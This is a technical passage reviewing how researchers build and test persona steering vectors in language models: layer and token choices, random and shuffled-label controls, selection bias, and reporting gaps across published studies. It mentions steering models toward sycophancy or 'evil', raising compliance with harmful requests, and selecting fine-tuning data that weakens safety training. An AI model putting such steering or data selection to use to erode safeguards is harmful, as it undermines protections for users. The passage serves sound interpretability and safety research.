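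The simpler scores did better than ordinary influence functions on opinions and medical advice, where the harmful text resembles what the "evil" direction represents. They were less reliable on maths, where Vector Filter sometimes failed to find the harmful examples at all. The simpler scores mainly measure what an example's text expresses, and a wrong sum doesn't express evil, so they can miss such examples even if training on many of them affects the model's character. For sycophancy, Projection Difference was the best method on opinions and medical advice, perhaps because the model was already somewhat sycophantic and the subtraction corrected for that.

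The simple scores are faster to compute. For 1,000 examples, Vector Filter took 57 seconds, Projection Difference 142 and Concept Influence 1,170, not counting the time to compute H. Vector Filter also gave the best overall results on a real collection of assistant conversations. Training Qwen2-7B on all the data raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that Vector Filter ranked safest gave the same instruction score and an evil score of 0.8. These differences in evil score are small on a 100-point scale.

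A direction that separates its own examples perfectly can still be a poor filter. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) used eight trait directions, all with a held-out AUROC of 1.0, to compare two kinds of training text for each of seven false facts. Only one kind tended to make the model misaligned. Sycophancy was the only trait that scored higher in that kind for all seven facts, by 0.24 to 0.56 standard deviations. Evil and callousness scored higher in the other kind for three facts each. The method also can't flag a trait if nobody has made a direction for it.

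Projection Difference takes longer than Vector Filter mainly because the model has to write its own answers. *DataShield* (2026) avoids this by using the projection at the last prompt token in place of the projection of the model's answer. This compares a response average with a single earlier token, so the score includes any general difference between the two positions. A difference that is the same for every example doesn't affect the ranking, but if it varies with the prompt, some examples will rank too high because of how their prompts end.

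Kowal and colleagues used trait directions from layer 20 in Qwen and layer 16 in Llama throughout, following the original persona-vector study, which had chosen those layers for steering. They did not test whether another layer would rank training data better. When they computed influence scores using gradients from only every fifth or sixth layer, the scores mostly correlated above 0.9 with those from all layers, though the correlation fell to 0.6 to 0.7 for medical advice and maths. That test varied which weights entered the gradient calculation, so it doesn't show that the layer of the trait direction is unimportant.

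*DataShield* varied the layer used to select data, using a direction for complying with requests. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fine-tuning on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples made attacks on the model's safety training much more successful, while fine-tuning on the 1,000 lowest-scoring ones preserved its safety. Comparing the fine-tuned models directly tests how well a layer selects data, but it requires a new training run for each layer.

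## Checking that a result does not hang on one setting

A direction may steer well only because of one lucky combination of prompts, token position and layer. Repeating the measurement with other settings can reveal this, but each extra setting adds another chance of a good score by luck. A researcher therefore has to vary the settings, then test the chosen one on questions that weren't used to choose it.

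### A test procedure

1. Fix the intended use, the measure and the smallest difference that would matter. An example is to raise the sycophancy score of written answers by at least 20 points while coherence stays above 75. A researcher who picks the measure afterwards can usually find one on which the direction works.
2. Divide the questions into three sets: one for making the direction, one for choosing settings and one for reporting the result. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, used 900, 300 and 300 questions for sycophancy, but had only 204, 68 and 68 for corrigibility.
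3. Start from a default and change one setting at a time. Useful changes are a second, independently written set of elicitation prompts, half as many examples, another token position, and a layer on either side.
4. Test combinations of the settings that are likely to interact.
5. For each alternative, record its cosine with the default direction at the same layer and its effect on behaviour. Choose a new coefficient each time, scaled to the layer's activation length, because a coefficient that suits one direction may be too strong for another.
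6. Choose the settings, freeze them and run the third set of questions once. If the result is disappointing, report it anyway. Going back to choose again would turn the third set into more selection data.

Two pairs of settings are worth testing together, as in step 4. Token position interacts with layer because the model may represent a trait at different depths before and during its answer. The choice of prompts interacts with sample size because varied prompts produce more scatter, so they may look worse than repetitive prompts at 50 answers but better at 500. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) treats the source text and token position as a single choice and varies it while keeping the later intervention fixed.

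This takes much less work than testing every combination. Four settings with three options each give 81 combinations. Changing one setting at a time requires testing nine of them, and completing the grids for the two pairs adds eight more.

### How the best of many settings inflates a score

How much luck adds to the best score in a sweep depends on the number of settings and questions. Hundia and colleagues scored each of their 110 multiple-choice settings (22 layers with five coefficients) on 50 validation questions. If all 110 had a true accuracy of 0.80, the standard error of each measured accuracy would be

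√(0.80 × 0.20 / 50) ≈ 0.06

If the errors were independent, the highest of the 110 scores would average about 0.93, compared with 0.89 for the highest of 15 and 0.86 for the highest of five. Shortlisting layers therefore reduces the bias from picking the highest score, as well as the computing time.

The shared questions make the errors correlated, and a correlation of ρ multiplies the inflation by √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.75 would halve the inflation, from 13 points to about 7.

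Hundia and colleagues avoided the bias by reporting accuracy on another 50 questions, but that estimate is still noisy. An accuracy of 0.80 on 50 questions has a 95% confidence interval of about 11 points either way, and narrowing that to 5 points takes about 250 questions.

Choosing the best setting sometimes inflates the result very little. Raj chose layers and coefficients for seven behaviours in four models, which gave 109 distinct settings, and then froze them. The average steering gain was 0.125 on the questions used for selection and 0.124 on fresh ones. Most of Raj's question sets had more than 50 questions, and Raj measured the probability of each answer, which is less noisy than counting right and wrong answers. The real differences between settings may also have been large compared with the noise. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*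 (2026) cites such large differences as the reason for sweeping with a small test set, such as 40 prompts for compassion.

In the same experiment, selection did cause problems when Raj looked for the strongest steering that lowered scores by at most one percentage point on any of three tests of knowledge and reasoning. The lower confidence bound also had to be within that limit. Twenty-four steered settings qualified. On fresh questions, 23 of them still had a reliable effect on the behaviour, but only nine still met the limit. Searching for the strongest setting just inside a limit favours settings that scored well on the capability tests by chance. Raj notes that the strict confidence bound may explain some of the failures, because a setting can fail it through noise alone. With a limit of three points, 44 of 55 settings passed the capability check again.

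### Why different vectors can have the same effect

Step 5 requires both the cosine and the effect because neither can replace the other. Venkatesh and Kurapath give a mathematical reason in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. They argue that a steering vector is not identifiable, meaning that a model's outputs don't determine a single vector, because infinitely many others would produce the same outputs.

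For a small push, the model's next-token scores change approximately in proportion to it:

scores after steering ≈ scores before + α J v

J is the Jacobian, a matrix that describes how each number in the activation affects each token's score. If some vector n has J n = 0, adding it to the activation changes no score. Then

J (v + n) = J v + J n = J v

so v and v + n steer identically, although they can point in very different directions. Any multiple of n works too, which is where the infinitely many alternatives come from.

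Suppose an activation has two numbers and the later layers use only the first. The directions (2, 1) and (2, −3) have a cosine of just 0.12, but adding either one raises the first number by 2, so they have the same effect on the output. They are not interchangeable for monitoring, because a projection uses both numbers. An activation of (0, 2) has a projection of 0.89 onto the first direction and −1.66 onto the second.

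The paper assumes that the model's calculations are smooth enough for the approximation, that the prompts are varied enough for different levels of the trait to produce different activations, and that steering can affect the output. The proof also needs a direction n that satisfies J n = 0 for every prompt, even though J changes from prompt to prompt. The paper's assumptions don't guarantee that such a direction exists. The result holds exactly only for the linear approximation, but practical steering often makes large changes to the activations.

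Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the idea on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using mean-difference directions for five traits, including formality and politeness. They added random vectors perpendicular to each direction and had classifiers score the steered text. Adding the vectors changed the scores by about 0.12 standard deviations on average in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, both below the 0.2 cutoff under which they consider a difference negligible.

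Adding a random vector to the direction tests only whether steering tolerates a random push in other directions, because the altered vector still contains the whole original. Even if the random vector is as long as the direction, their sum has a cosine of 0.71 with the direction and moves activations just as far along it. This tolerance is also why directions from small samples can work.

Their other comparison used vectors that differed more. Directions from PCA had cosines of −0.54 to 0.32 with the mean differences, yet the two kinds of steered text never differed by more than about 0.25 standard deviations. For sentiment in Llama, the cosine was −0.54 and the difference was only 0.19. But two vectors can produce similar text because both work or because neither does much, and this comparison doesn't include each vector's gain over unsteered text. The second explanation is worth checking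 when the vectors point in partly opposite directions.

The next-token scores also show that the random additions changed the model's outputs, though the classifiers barely detected it. Across the ten combinations of trait and model, the additions changed those scores 54% to 105% as much as the original steering did. The researchers also used the variation in activations across 200 prompts to estimate how many directions have no effect, rather than measuring J directly. With one activation per prompt, that variation can span at most 199 directions, so nearly all of Llama's 4,096 would look unused regardless of how the model worked.

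The mathematical point holds despite these objections, and it means that successful steering can't prove that a vector is the model's own representation of a trait. It doesn't imply that steering fails, and Venkatesh and Kurapath call the limitation "representational, not functional". Nor does it imply that every vector works or that the mean difference is arbitrary, since a given set of examples has only one mean difference.

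### What cosines can and cannot show

In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) measured how a vector's effect depends on its cosine with a mean-difference direction from layer 28 of Qwen3-14B, intended to reduce sycophancy. They compared this direction with 960 other vectors, adjusting each coefficient so that every vector changed the next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts by the same amount. The table gives average effects for groups of vectors with similar cosines.

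| Cosine with the direction | Share of the direction's effect |
|---|---|
| −0.88 | −80% |
| −0.49 | −17% |
| 0.00 | 29% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 85% |
| 0.69 | 91% |
| 0.90 | 97% |

A vector with a cosine of 0.30 had almost three-quarters of the effect, while vectors pointing the other way made the model more sycophantic. These results come from one behaviour at one layer of one model, and the groups mix vectors made in different ways, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. Still, they are consistent with the "evil" directions from OLMo, which all steered the model despite cosines below 0.5.

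A high cosine is not conclusive either, because two directions can agree almost perfectly when both contain the same unwanted difference, as in the earlier example of rude answers that were also short. Even at a cosine of 0.90, each vector has a component perpendicular to the other that is 0.44 times its own length, which is large enough that the two could have different side effects.

Cosines between the directions for different traits predict the side effects of steering poorly too. Raj steered with each of seven behaviours while measuring the other six, at seven depths in four models. The rank correlation between the cosine of two directions and the effect of steering with one on the other's behaviour was 0.29. The size of the cosine had almost no relationship with the size of the effect (0.04).

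The cosine between two directions is most useful for deciding what to test next, because it does not show whether either direction works or captures the trait. If changing the prompts lowers the cosine far more than split-half noise would, it is worth reading the answers from the two sets of prompts side by side.

### Controls

The simplest control replaces the direction with a random vector of the same length, at the same layer and with the same coefficient. If the trait score rises as much as before, the model is responding to the disturbance itself rather than to the particular direction. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random vector lowered the rate of one measured category by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at the two highest strengths. The real direction had larger effects, which remained after subtracting the random vector's, but comparing only with unsteered text would have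 given the wrong size for them.

One random vector is too few to compare against. If the real direction were no better than random, it would still beat all of 19 random vectors one time in 20, and all of three random vectors one time in four. Some studies fix the set in advance. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), for example, uses the same five random vectors for every prompt and answer format. It also checks whether steering follows the meaning of an answer or its label, which is a useful control for any direction made from multiple-choice questions.

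Random vectors are nearly perpendicular to the real direction, so outperforming them rules out very little. Shuffling the labels is a stricter control. The researcher keeps the same activations, randomly reassigns the labels that mark which ones show the trait, and computes the direction again. The new direction has the same general kind of variation, but the labels used to compute it are no longer related to the trait.

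Moskvoretskii and colleagues used both controls on four traits at five snapshots of OLMo-3-7B, with three random and three shuffled vectors for each trait and snapshot. The controls' effects stayed near zero, and the real directions' effects were three to ten times as large. Neither control raised the evil score. For sycophancy, the controls lowered the score in eight of ten comparisons, while the real direction raised it by up to 42.5 points. Three vectors per control would be weak evidence for a single trait and snapshot, but the gap is large and recurs across traits and snapshots, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

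Shuffling can, however, leave much of the real direction in place by chance. Suppose a researcher reverses each of 100 pairs with probability one half, and 60 happen to keep their original order. The average then retains a fifth of the real direction, and scaling the average back to full length enlarges that part. If the variance of the paired differences is three times the squared length of the real direction (r = 3), the noise is √(3/100) ≈ 0.17 of that length, compared with 0.2 for the leftover signal. The shuffled vector therefore has a cosine of 0.2/√(0.04 + 0.03) ≈ 0.76 with the real one. Luo and colleagues found that about a quarter of their 320 shuffled vectors had cosines above 0.5 with the real direction, and the four that had a larger effect than the real direction all had cosines above 0.80.

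Adding pairs doesn't solve this problem, because the leftover signal and the noise shrink at the same rate. Reversing exactly half of the pairs removes the part that all pairs share. Luo and colleagues did this in a later test by reversing eight of every 16. Shuffled vectors are as likely to point away from the trait as towards it, so their effects can average to zero even when individual vectors steer strongly. Studies should therefore report the spread of effects and the cosines along with the average.

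Scoring unrelated traits tests whether a direction is specific to its intended trait. The researcher can steer towards sycophancy and also score rudeness and humour, or steer with a humour direction and score sycophancy. If all the scores rise together, the direction may represent role-play or obedience to the elicitation prompt. A mirrored test can reveal more. Luo and colleagues tested directions meant to make models stick to the facts when the user was wrong, then repeated the test with users who were right. In three of four combinations of model and scoring method, steering made the model favour the correct answer more when the user was wrong and less when the user was right, so it may simply have made the model disagree with the user.

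Coherence scores detect damaged text that a judge could mistake for the trait, but not every kind of damage. Raj's settings with the three-point limit lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems outside the protected tests, by an average of 10 percentage points. With only 64 questions per test, the drop was clear in 14 of 56 cases. Some steered answers also never ended, which a multiple-choice test can't detect.

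Scoring the same answers with a second judge shows whether a result depends on the choice of judge. The second judge should come from a different model family and receive no information about how the answers were produced. Two judges can still agree because they share a mistake, so people should also rate a sample of the answers. In the study by Luo and colleagues, the automatic judge's agreement with human raters (macro-F1) was only 0.56, below the 0.80 required by the study plan. They treated the results that relied on that judge alone as descriptive.

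### An invented example

Suppose a researcher wants to make a 32-layer model more sycophantic to test a detector, and would also like to use the direction to score finished answers. Coherence must stay above 75. The researcher compares 12 directions, one for each combination of two token positions, three layers (12, 16 and 20) and two prompt sets (A and B) written by different people.

The researcher tests each direction at four steering coefficients on 100 selection questions and keeps the best coefficient that satisfies the coherence limit. The unsteered sycophancy score is 12 out of 100. The researcher computes each direction's AUROC from the response averages of the same finished answers. The standard errors are about 3 points for a gain and 0.02 for an AUROC.

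| Token position | Layer | Cosine between A and B | Gain, A | Gain, B | AUROC, A | AUROC, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response average | 12 | 0.81 | 14 | 11 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Response average | 16 | 0.78 | 41 | 38 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Response average | 20 | 0.74 | 33 | 30 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Last prompt token | 12 | 0.52 | 35 | 17 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Last prompt token | 16 | 0.47 | 44 | 21 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
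| Last prompt token | 20 | 0.44 | 19 | 16 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

The highest gain, 44, comes from the last prompt token at layer 16 with prompt set A. With prompt set B, the gain at the same position and layer falls to 21, a drop larger than the noise. The response average at layer 16 gives 41 with set A and 38 with set B. The researcher chooses the response average at layer 16 with prompt set A because its gain is within the noise of the highest and changes little when the prompts change.

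Changing one setting at a time could have hidden the interaction between token position and layer. With prompt set A, switching from the response average to the last prompt token at layer 20 lowers the gain from 33 to 19, which makes the last prompt token look like a poor choice. At layer 16, with the same prompts, the two positions are about equally good.

The cosines between directions do not reliably predict how well they steer. The directions from the two prompt sets are most similar for the response average at layer 12, where steering is weakest. At layer 16 with prompt set A, the directions from the two token positions steer about equally well, with gains of 41 and 44, but their cosine is only 0.31 (not in the table). Split-half tests suggest that noise alone would lower the cosines between A and B to about 0.90, so the prompt sets do produce different directions.

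The researcher keeps the settings fixed and tests them on 200 new questions. The gain is 37 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 33 to 41. With prompt set B, the gain is 36 points. Twenty random vectors change the score by −5 to 4 points, and 20 vectors with exactly half the pairs reversed change it by −8 to 9. Rudeness rises by 3 points and coherence is 83. The gain is 31 points with a second judge.

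The researcher can conclude that this direction makes this model's answers substantially more sycophantic, and that the effect doesn't depend on which of the two prompt sets produced the direction. Nobody tested layers 15 and 17, so the results don't show that layer 16 is better than either. They also don't show that the response average is better for other traits. For monitoring, layer 20 has a slightly higher AUROC than layer 16, but the difference is too small to choose between them without more examples.

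### Signs of a bad setting

Most of these signs have more than one possible cause, so the table lists the most likely one and a check that would help confirm it.

| Sign | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Directions from two halves of the data disagree | Too few independent prompts or answers | Add prompt pairs before adding repeated answers |
| The halves agree, but steering does little at any coefficient | The layer is too early or too late, or the direction captures vocabulary | Try middle layers and read the extraction answers |
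| Text breaks down before the trait appears | The direction is noisy, or the push is too large for the layer | Use more examples and scale the push to activation length |
| Random vectors raise the trait score too | The judge mistakes damaged text for the trait | Read the answers and tighten the coherence limit |
| Adding and subtracting the direction both raise the score | Any disturbance produces the effect | Compare with random vectors in both directions |
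| Several unrelated traits rise together | The prompts elicit role-play or a general change of tone | Rewrite the contrasting prompts to match in style |
| A second prompt set removes most of the effect | The direction contains the wording of the first set | Combine several independently written sets |
| The gain falls sharply on fresh questions | The sweep selected a lucky setting | Test fewer settings on more questions |
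| Steering changes multiple-choice answers but not writing | The direction captures the answer format | Make a new direction from written answers |

Raj's results include two of these signs. Adding the hallucination direction and subtracting it both raised the average hallucination score of written answers from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a scale from 0 to 4, although the settings came from a search on multiple-choice questions. Steering worked as intended for sycophancy, with average scores of 1.35 after subtracting the direction, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 after adding it.

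## How published studies choose and report these settings

Some researchers explain fully how they chose their prompts, examples, tokens and layer, and others only list the settings. The table compares nine studies from 2025 and 2026, most of which steer models or study their personas. *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) describes a tool for people who write system prompts for their own chatbots. The tool projects a prompt onto eight trait directions to predict how the chatbot will behave.

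These studies are examples, so the table can't show how common any practice is. It leaves out the judge's filter where a study's methods description doesn't mention one.

| Study | Model and layer | Reason for the layer | Tokens | Prompts, questions and filter | Alternatives tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kowal and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B: 20; Llama 3.1 8B: 16 | Original persona-vector study | Not restated | Not restated | None for the direction |
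| Moskvoretskii and colleagues | OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B: 16 or 20 | Earlier findings | Response average | 5 pairs × 20 questions; trait and coherence above 50 | Prompt forms, judges |
| Bas and Novak | Llama 3.1 8B: 15 | "Prior literature" | Not stated | 5 prompts per side × 20 questions | Number of examples, coefficients |
| Wu and Henriksson | Qwen3-4B: 20; Qwen3-32B: 32; gpt-oss-20b: 12 | About half the depth | Response average | 5 pairs × 20 questions; trait and coherence at least 50 | Two other token choices, computed but not reported |
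| Lu and colleagues | Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B, Llama 3.3 70B: middle layer | Default | Response average | 5 prompts × 240 questions per character; judge sorts by degree of role-play | PCA in place of the mean difference |
| *Persona Non Grata* | Llama 3.1 8B: 8 to 15 together | Fixed range, remapped for other models | Last token of a sentence | 200 written sentence pairs per trait | Coefficients, in Llama |
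| *Persona Vectors in Games* | Qwen2.5-7B: 20 | "Stable and interpretable effects" | Response average | 5 pairs × 50 questions; one answer at least 50, the other below | Coefficients |
| Zeng and colleagues | Qwen3-8B: usually best at 20; gpt-oss-20b: at 15 | Steering sweep | Response average | 40 questions per trait | Layers, coefficients |
| Karny and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B: 20 | Sweep for monitoring | Response average | 5 pairs × 40 questions; above 50 or below 50 | Layers |

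### Four kinds of reason for a layer

Researchers can take a layer from earlier work, apply a rule of thumb, keep a layer that seems to work, or sweep across layers and report the results.

Kowal and colleagues took their layers and models from the original persona-vector study, so the layers match the models. Moskvoretskii and colleagues cite the same study for the finding that mid-to-late layers steer personas best, but they used two other models. That finding suggests a range of layers but doesn't explain their choices within it. In OLMo they steered humour at layer 20 and the other three traits, including impoliteness, at layer 16. In Apertus they steered impoliteness at layer 20. Readers can see this variation only because the paper lists the layer and coefficient for every trait, which is good practice.

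Bas and Novak explain their choice of layer 15 only when discussing the study's limitations, where they attribute it to "prior literature" without naming a study. They add that different behaviours are probably localised at different depths, and that a layer sweep might improve the results for behaviours that steered poorly.

Wu and Henriksson used one layer per model, about halfway through, for every trait. They chose layer 32 of 64 in Qwen3-32B, layer 12 of 24 in gpt-oss-20b, and layer 20 of 36 in Qwen3-4B, which is slightly past the midpoint. They too cite the original persona-vector study, but for the claim that middle layers work best. That study used layer 16 of 32 in Llama, which is halfway through, and layer 20 of 28 in Qwen, which is 71% of the way through, so its choices fit both descriptions. A researcher with a 36-layer model could therefore cite it for any layer from 18 to 26.

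Lu and colleagues also used the middle layer by default. They computed the Assistant Axis at every layer and compared it with the main axis of variation among their characters, which they found with PCA. The cosine similarity between the two was above 0.60 at all layers and above 0.71 at the middle one. The two methods therefore agree fairly well at every layer, though this doesn't show where steering works best.

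*Persona Vectors in Games* focuses on layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B because it gave stable and interpretable effects. This suggests that the layer works, but not that it works better than neighbouring layers. The original study also used this layer for most traits in this model, so it's hard to know how much the choice was based on observation and how much on precedent.

A sweep gives the strongest reason for choosing a setting, but its result depends on how the researchers summarise it. When Zeng and colleagues classified traits by how well they could be steered, they averaged the gain at the highest coefficient over all the layers they tested. A trait that gained 40 points at one of five layers and nothing at the other four would average 8, below their cutoff of 10. If its starting score was also low, it would count as intractable despite steering well at one layer. They added layers 30 and 35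 partway through the project, which shifted some averages by a few points but changed no labels. Publishing the gain at each layer would let readers summarise the results themselves.

Karny and colleagues compared layers to choose one for monitoring. For each trait, a language model wrote 25 system prompts, five at each of five levels of the trait. The researchers projected these prompts onto the trait direction at every layer and fitted a straight line relating the projections to the levels. They chose the layer with the highest average R², the share of variance that the line explains. Such a sweep takes little compute because the model only reads the prompts and doesn't generate steered answers.

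At the chosen layer, R² ranged from 0.34 for hallucination to 0.90. The researchers appear to have used the same prompts to choose the layer and to report these values, which may inflate them, though probably only slightly because they chose a single layer for all eight traits. A bigger problem is that the test compares the projection with the trait level the prompt was meant to request. A prompt that asks for mild flattery could get the right score even if the chatbot then flatters constantly.

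### Tokens and answers

Six of the nine studies state that they average over the response tokens. Wu and Henriksson computed three versions of each direction, using the average over the prompt, the average over the response, and the last prompt token. They report results only for the response average, which they used to match the code that accompanies the paper. Steering with all three would have tripled the number of steered runs, but the cosines between them would have taken almost no compute and would have shown how much the choice of tokens changes the direction.

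Even studies that use a "response average" can average over different amounts of text. Moskvoretskii and colleagues cut answers off at 64 tokens, because models without chat training don't learn to end their turn. Zeng and colleagues allowed up to 1,000 tokens. The first average may cover only the opening sentences of an answer and the second a whole essay, so a trait that builds up slowly would be much weaker in the first.

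*Persona Non Grata* used ready-made sentences, so the model never wrote in character during extraction. Its results for a trait such as agreeableness may therefore not match those from a direction averaged over a model's own agreeable answers.

Bas and Novak describe their settings less clearly. They say they fed each prompt and question through Llama and extracted activations at layer 15, which suggests that they used no answers. But they also say their method follows the original persona-vector study, which averages over answers. Anyone rebuilding their directions would have to choose between the response average, the prompt average and the last prompt token. The negative prompts elicited "opposite or neutral behavior", and it isn't clear which behaviours got which contrast. The number of examples is also unclear, because fifty behaviours with 200 examples each would make 10,000, but the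 paper gives a total of 2,000.

Karny and colleagues made directions from response averages but used them to score the last token of the system prompt. They found that shorter prompts got more extreme scores than longer ones with the same meaning, and that scores were reliable only for complete, properly punctuated sentences. The sensitivity to punctuation is unsurprising, since the score comes from the final token. They suggest that length matters because averaging more tokens adds noise, but a score from one token involves no such averaging. Either the explanation is wrong or the scores involved averaging that the formula leaves out.

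Filters can also differ more than they appear to. Four of the studies in the table set the judge's threshold for the trait at 50, but only two of those also report a coherence threshold. *Persona Vectors in Games* kept a pair only if both answers fell on the right side of 50. Karny and colleagues judged each answer separately, which can leave the two groups of answers covering different questions.

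The number of answers that pass the filter matters more than these details. Zeng and colleagues got only refusals from gpt-oss-20b when the system prompt contained the word "evil". Wu and Henriksson report an "evil" direction from the same model, even though their sample instruction begins "Your responses should demonstrate evil intentions". Perhaps their other instructions avoided the word, or perhaps a few answers passed and the direction is an average over those few. Steering with this direction lowered the quality of the model's answers more than steering with any other trait's direction did. They don't report how many answers passed for each trait, so a reader can't tell a well-estimated direction from a very noisy one.

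How a study counts refusals can also change its steering scores. Bas and Novak treated refusals as missing and averaged the remaining scores. If a steered model refuses 60 of 100 requests and the other 40 answers score 80 for malice, this method gives an average of 80. Counting each refusal as zero would give 32. Both measures are reasonable, but only the second includes refusals in the average, so comparing one study's 80 with another's 32 would be a mistake.

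### The case for inherited defaults

Using the same settings as an earlier study makes results easier to compare. Kowal and colleagues reused the original study's implementation to keep results comparable, since one of the methods they were testing came from that study. Using default settings also avoids a steering sweep, which can take about ten hours of computing per trait.

Fixing the layer in advance also avoids the inflated scores that come from testing many layers and picking the best. A layer inherited from earlier work may still be a poor choice.

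A poor choice of layer also weakens some conclusions less than others. Kowal and colleagues found that methods using a trait direction often identified harmful training examples better than ordinary influence functions, which don't use one. If layer 20 was a bad choice, it made the better-performing methods less accurate, so a better layer would probably have increased their advantage. Moskvoretskii and colleagues similarly argue that their own settings mainly affect how strong a direction looks, not whether they detect it.

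### The case against

That argument doesn't apply to negative results. Bas and Novak conclude that steering is ineffective for imitating public figures, but they tested it at a single layer and acknowledge that another might have worked better. Moskvoretskii and colleagues report that humour barely emerges as a steerable trait by the end of OLMo's pretraining. They steered humour with a vector 0.3 times as long as the average activation, compared with 0.5 for the other three traits. They chose the coefficients to keep the text coherent, so stronger steering may not have been possible at layer 20, though it might have been at another layer.

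Comparisons between traits or models can mislead for the same reason. A default setting may suit one model but not another, and the resulting gap then looks like a difference between the models themselves.

The same layer number falls at a different relative depth in models with different numbers of layers. Layer 20 is 71% of the way through Qwen2.5-7B but only 63% of the way through a 32-layer model, where the equivalent would be layer 23. Converting layers to percentages avoids this problem if the calculation is right. *Persona Non Grata* steered layers 8 to 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, which are 25% to 47% of the way through, and aimed for the same percentage range in other models. But its formula spreads eight layers across all the layers with stored directions. For Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, it gives layers between 20 and 42, or 32% to 68%. For Qwen3.5-9B, which has 32 layers like Llama,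 it gives every second layer from 8 to 22.

They also added length-1 vectors with the same coefficient in all four models of their main comparison, so the steering was weaker relative to the activations in models with longer activations. Steering made Llama far more likely than Gemma or Qwen to comply with harmful requests, which they attributed to architectural differences. Some of the gap could come from steering the models at different depths and relative strengths. The main finding about Llama, that the most dangerous personas under steering differ from those under prompting, doesn't depend on the comparison between models.

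Wu and Henriksson's use of a fixed coefficient with raw vectors raises the same doubt. Steering changed gpt-oss-20b's grades for school answers about six times as much as it changed the Qwen models' grades. Wu and Henriksson say the size of the change depends on architecture, but it could also reflect a difference in the relative strength of the steering.

New traits and uses may also need different layers, since hallucination did in the original study and the best layers for reading and steering differ.

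Widespread use of a default is also weak evidence that it is a good one. If ten studies steer at layer 20 because the first one did, their results show that layer 20 can work, but not that layer 16 or 23 would do worse. As a compromise, a study can keep the inherited setting for its main result and repeat one central measurement at two other layers. This takes little extra work, preserves the comparison with earlier studies, and gives some idea of how much the result depends on the default layer.

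### What a layer number leaves out

Layer numbers can be ambiguous even within a single piece of software. In Hugging Face's Transformers library, which Moskvoretskii and colleagues used, the list of stored activations starts with the token embeddings at entry 0, so entry 16 is the output of the 16th layer. But the library numbers the layers themselves from 0, so steering that output means modifying layer 15.

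Layer 15, which Bas and Novak steered in Llama 3.1 8B, may therefore be the same as layer 16 in the original study. Being one layer off may make little difference if neighbouring layers behave alike, but it could matter where the direction changes sharply from one layer to the next.

Karny and colleagues used another library, TransformerLens, which also numbers layers from 0 and can store the residual stream before, within and after each one. They describe their choice as layer 20 of 26, but Llama 3.2 3B has 28 layers, so the layer is either 77% or 71% of the way through, depending on which total is right. Two other papers give details that would prevent such confusion. *Persona Vectors in Games* states that its layers run from 1 to 28, and Lu and colleagues specify that they read the residual stream after the MLP.

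A steering coefficient of 0.5 could steer a model by different amounts in two studies, even when both scale coefficients to the length of the activations. Lu and colleagues measured that length on a large set of real chat conversations and steered every token. Moskvoretskii and colleagues measured it at the last prompt token of their extraction prompts and steered only the tokens of the answer.

### What another group needs to rebuild a direction

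Readers can find many of these settings in published code, but running the code may not reproduce the model's original answers. Zeng and colleagues did not set a global random seed, and they note that releasing the generated answers is the best way to let others reproduce their results. For harmful traits, researchers may have good reason to withhold the answers and the vectors, as Zeng and colleagues plan to do for "evil". Researchers could still use the same code to make and publish a direction for a harmless trait, so that other groups can check their own versions of the pipeline against it.

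A paper or its appendix should state:

- the exact model, its chat template, and whether any reasoning mode was on
- the full text of the elicitation prompts and extraction questions, and whether the contrast is an opposite or a neutral one
- how the model generated its answers, including the sampling temperature, the length limit and the number of answers per prompt and question
- the judge model, its instructions and thresholds, how it handles refusals, and how many answers survived on each side for each trait
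- which tokens went into the average, whether the elicitation prompt was in the context at that point, and whether each answer or each token had equal weight
- the layer, the total number of layers, where the count starts, and whether the reading comes before or after the MLP
- how the researchers chose the layer, which others they tried, and the results at each
- the length of the direction, the average activation length and the text it comes from, the coefficient, and the tokens that received the push
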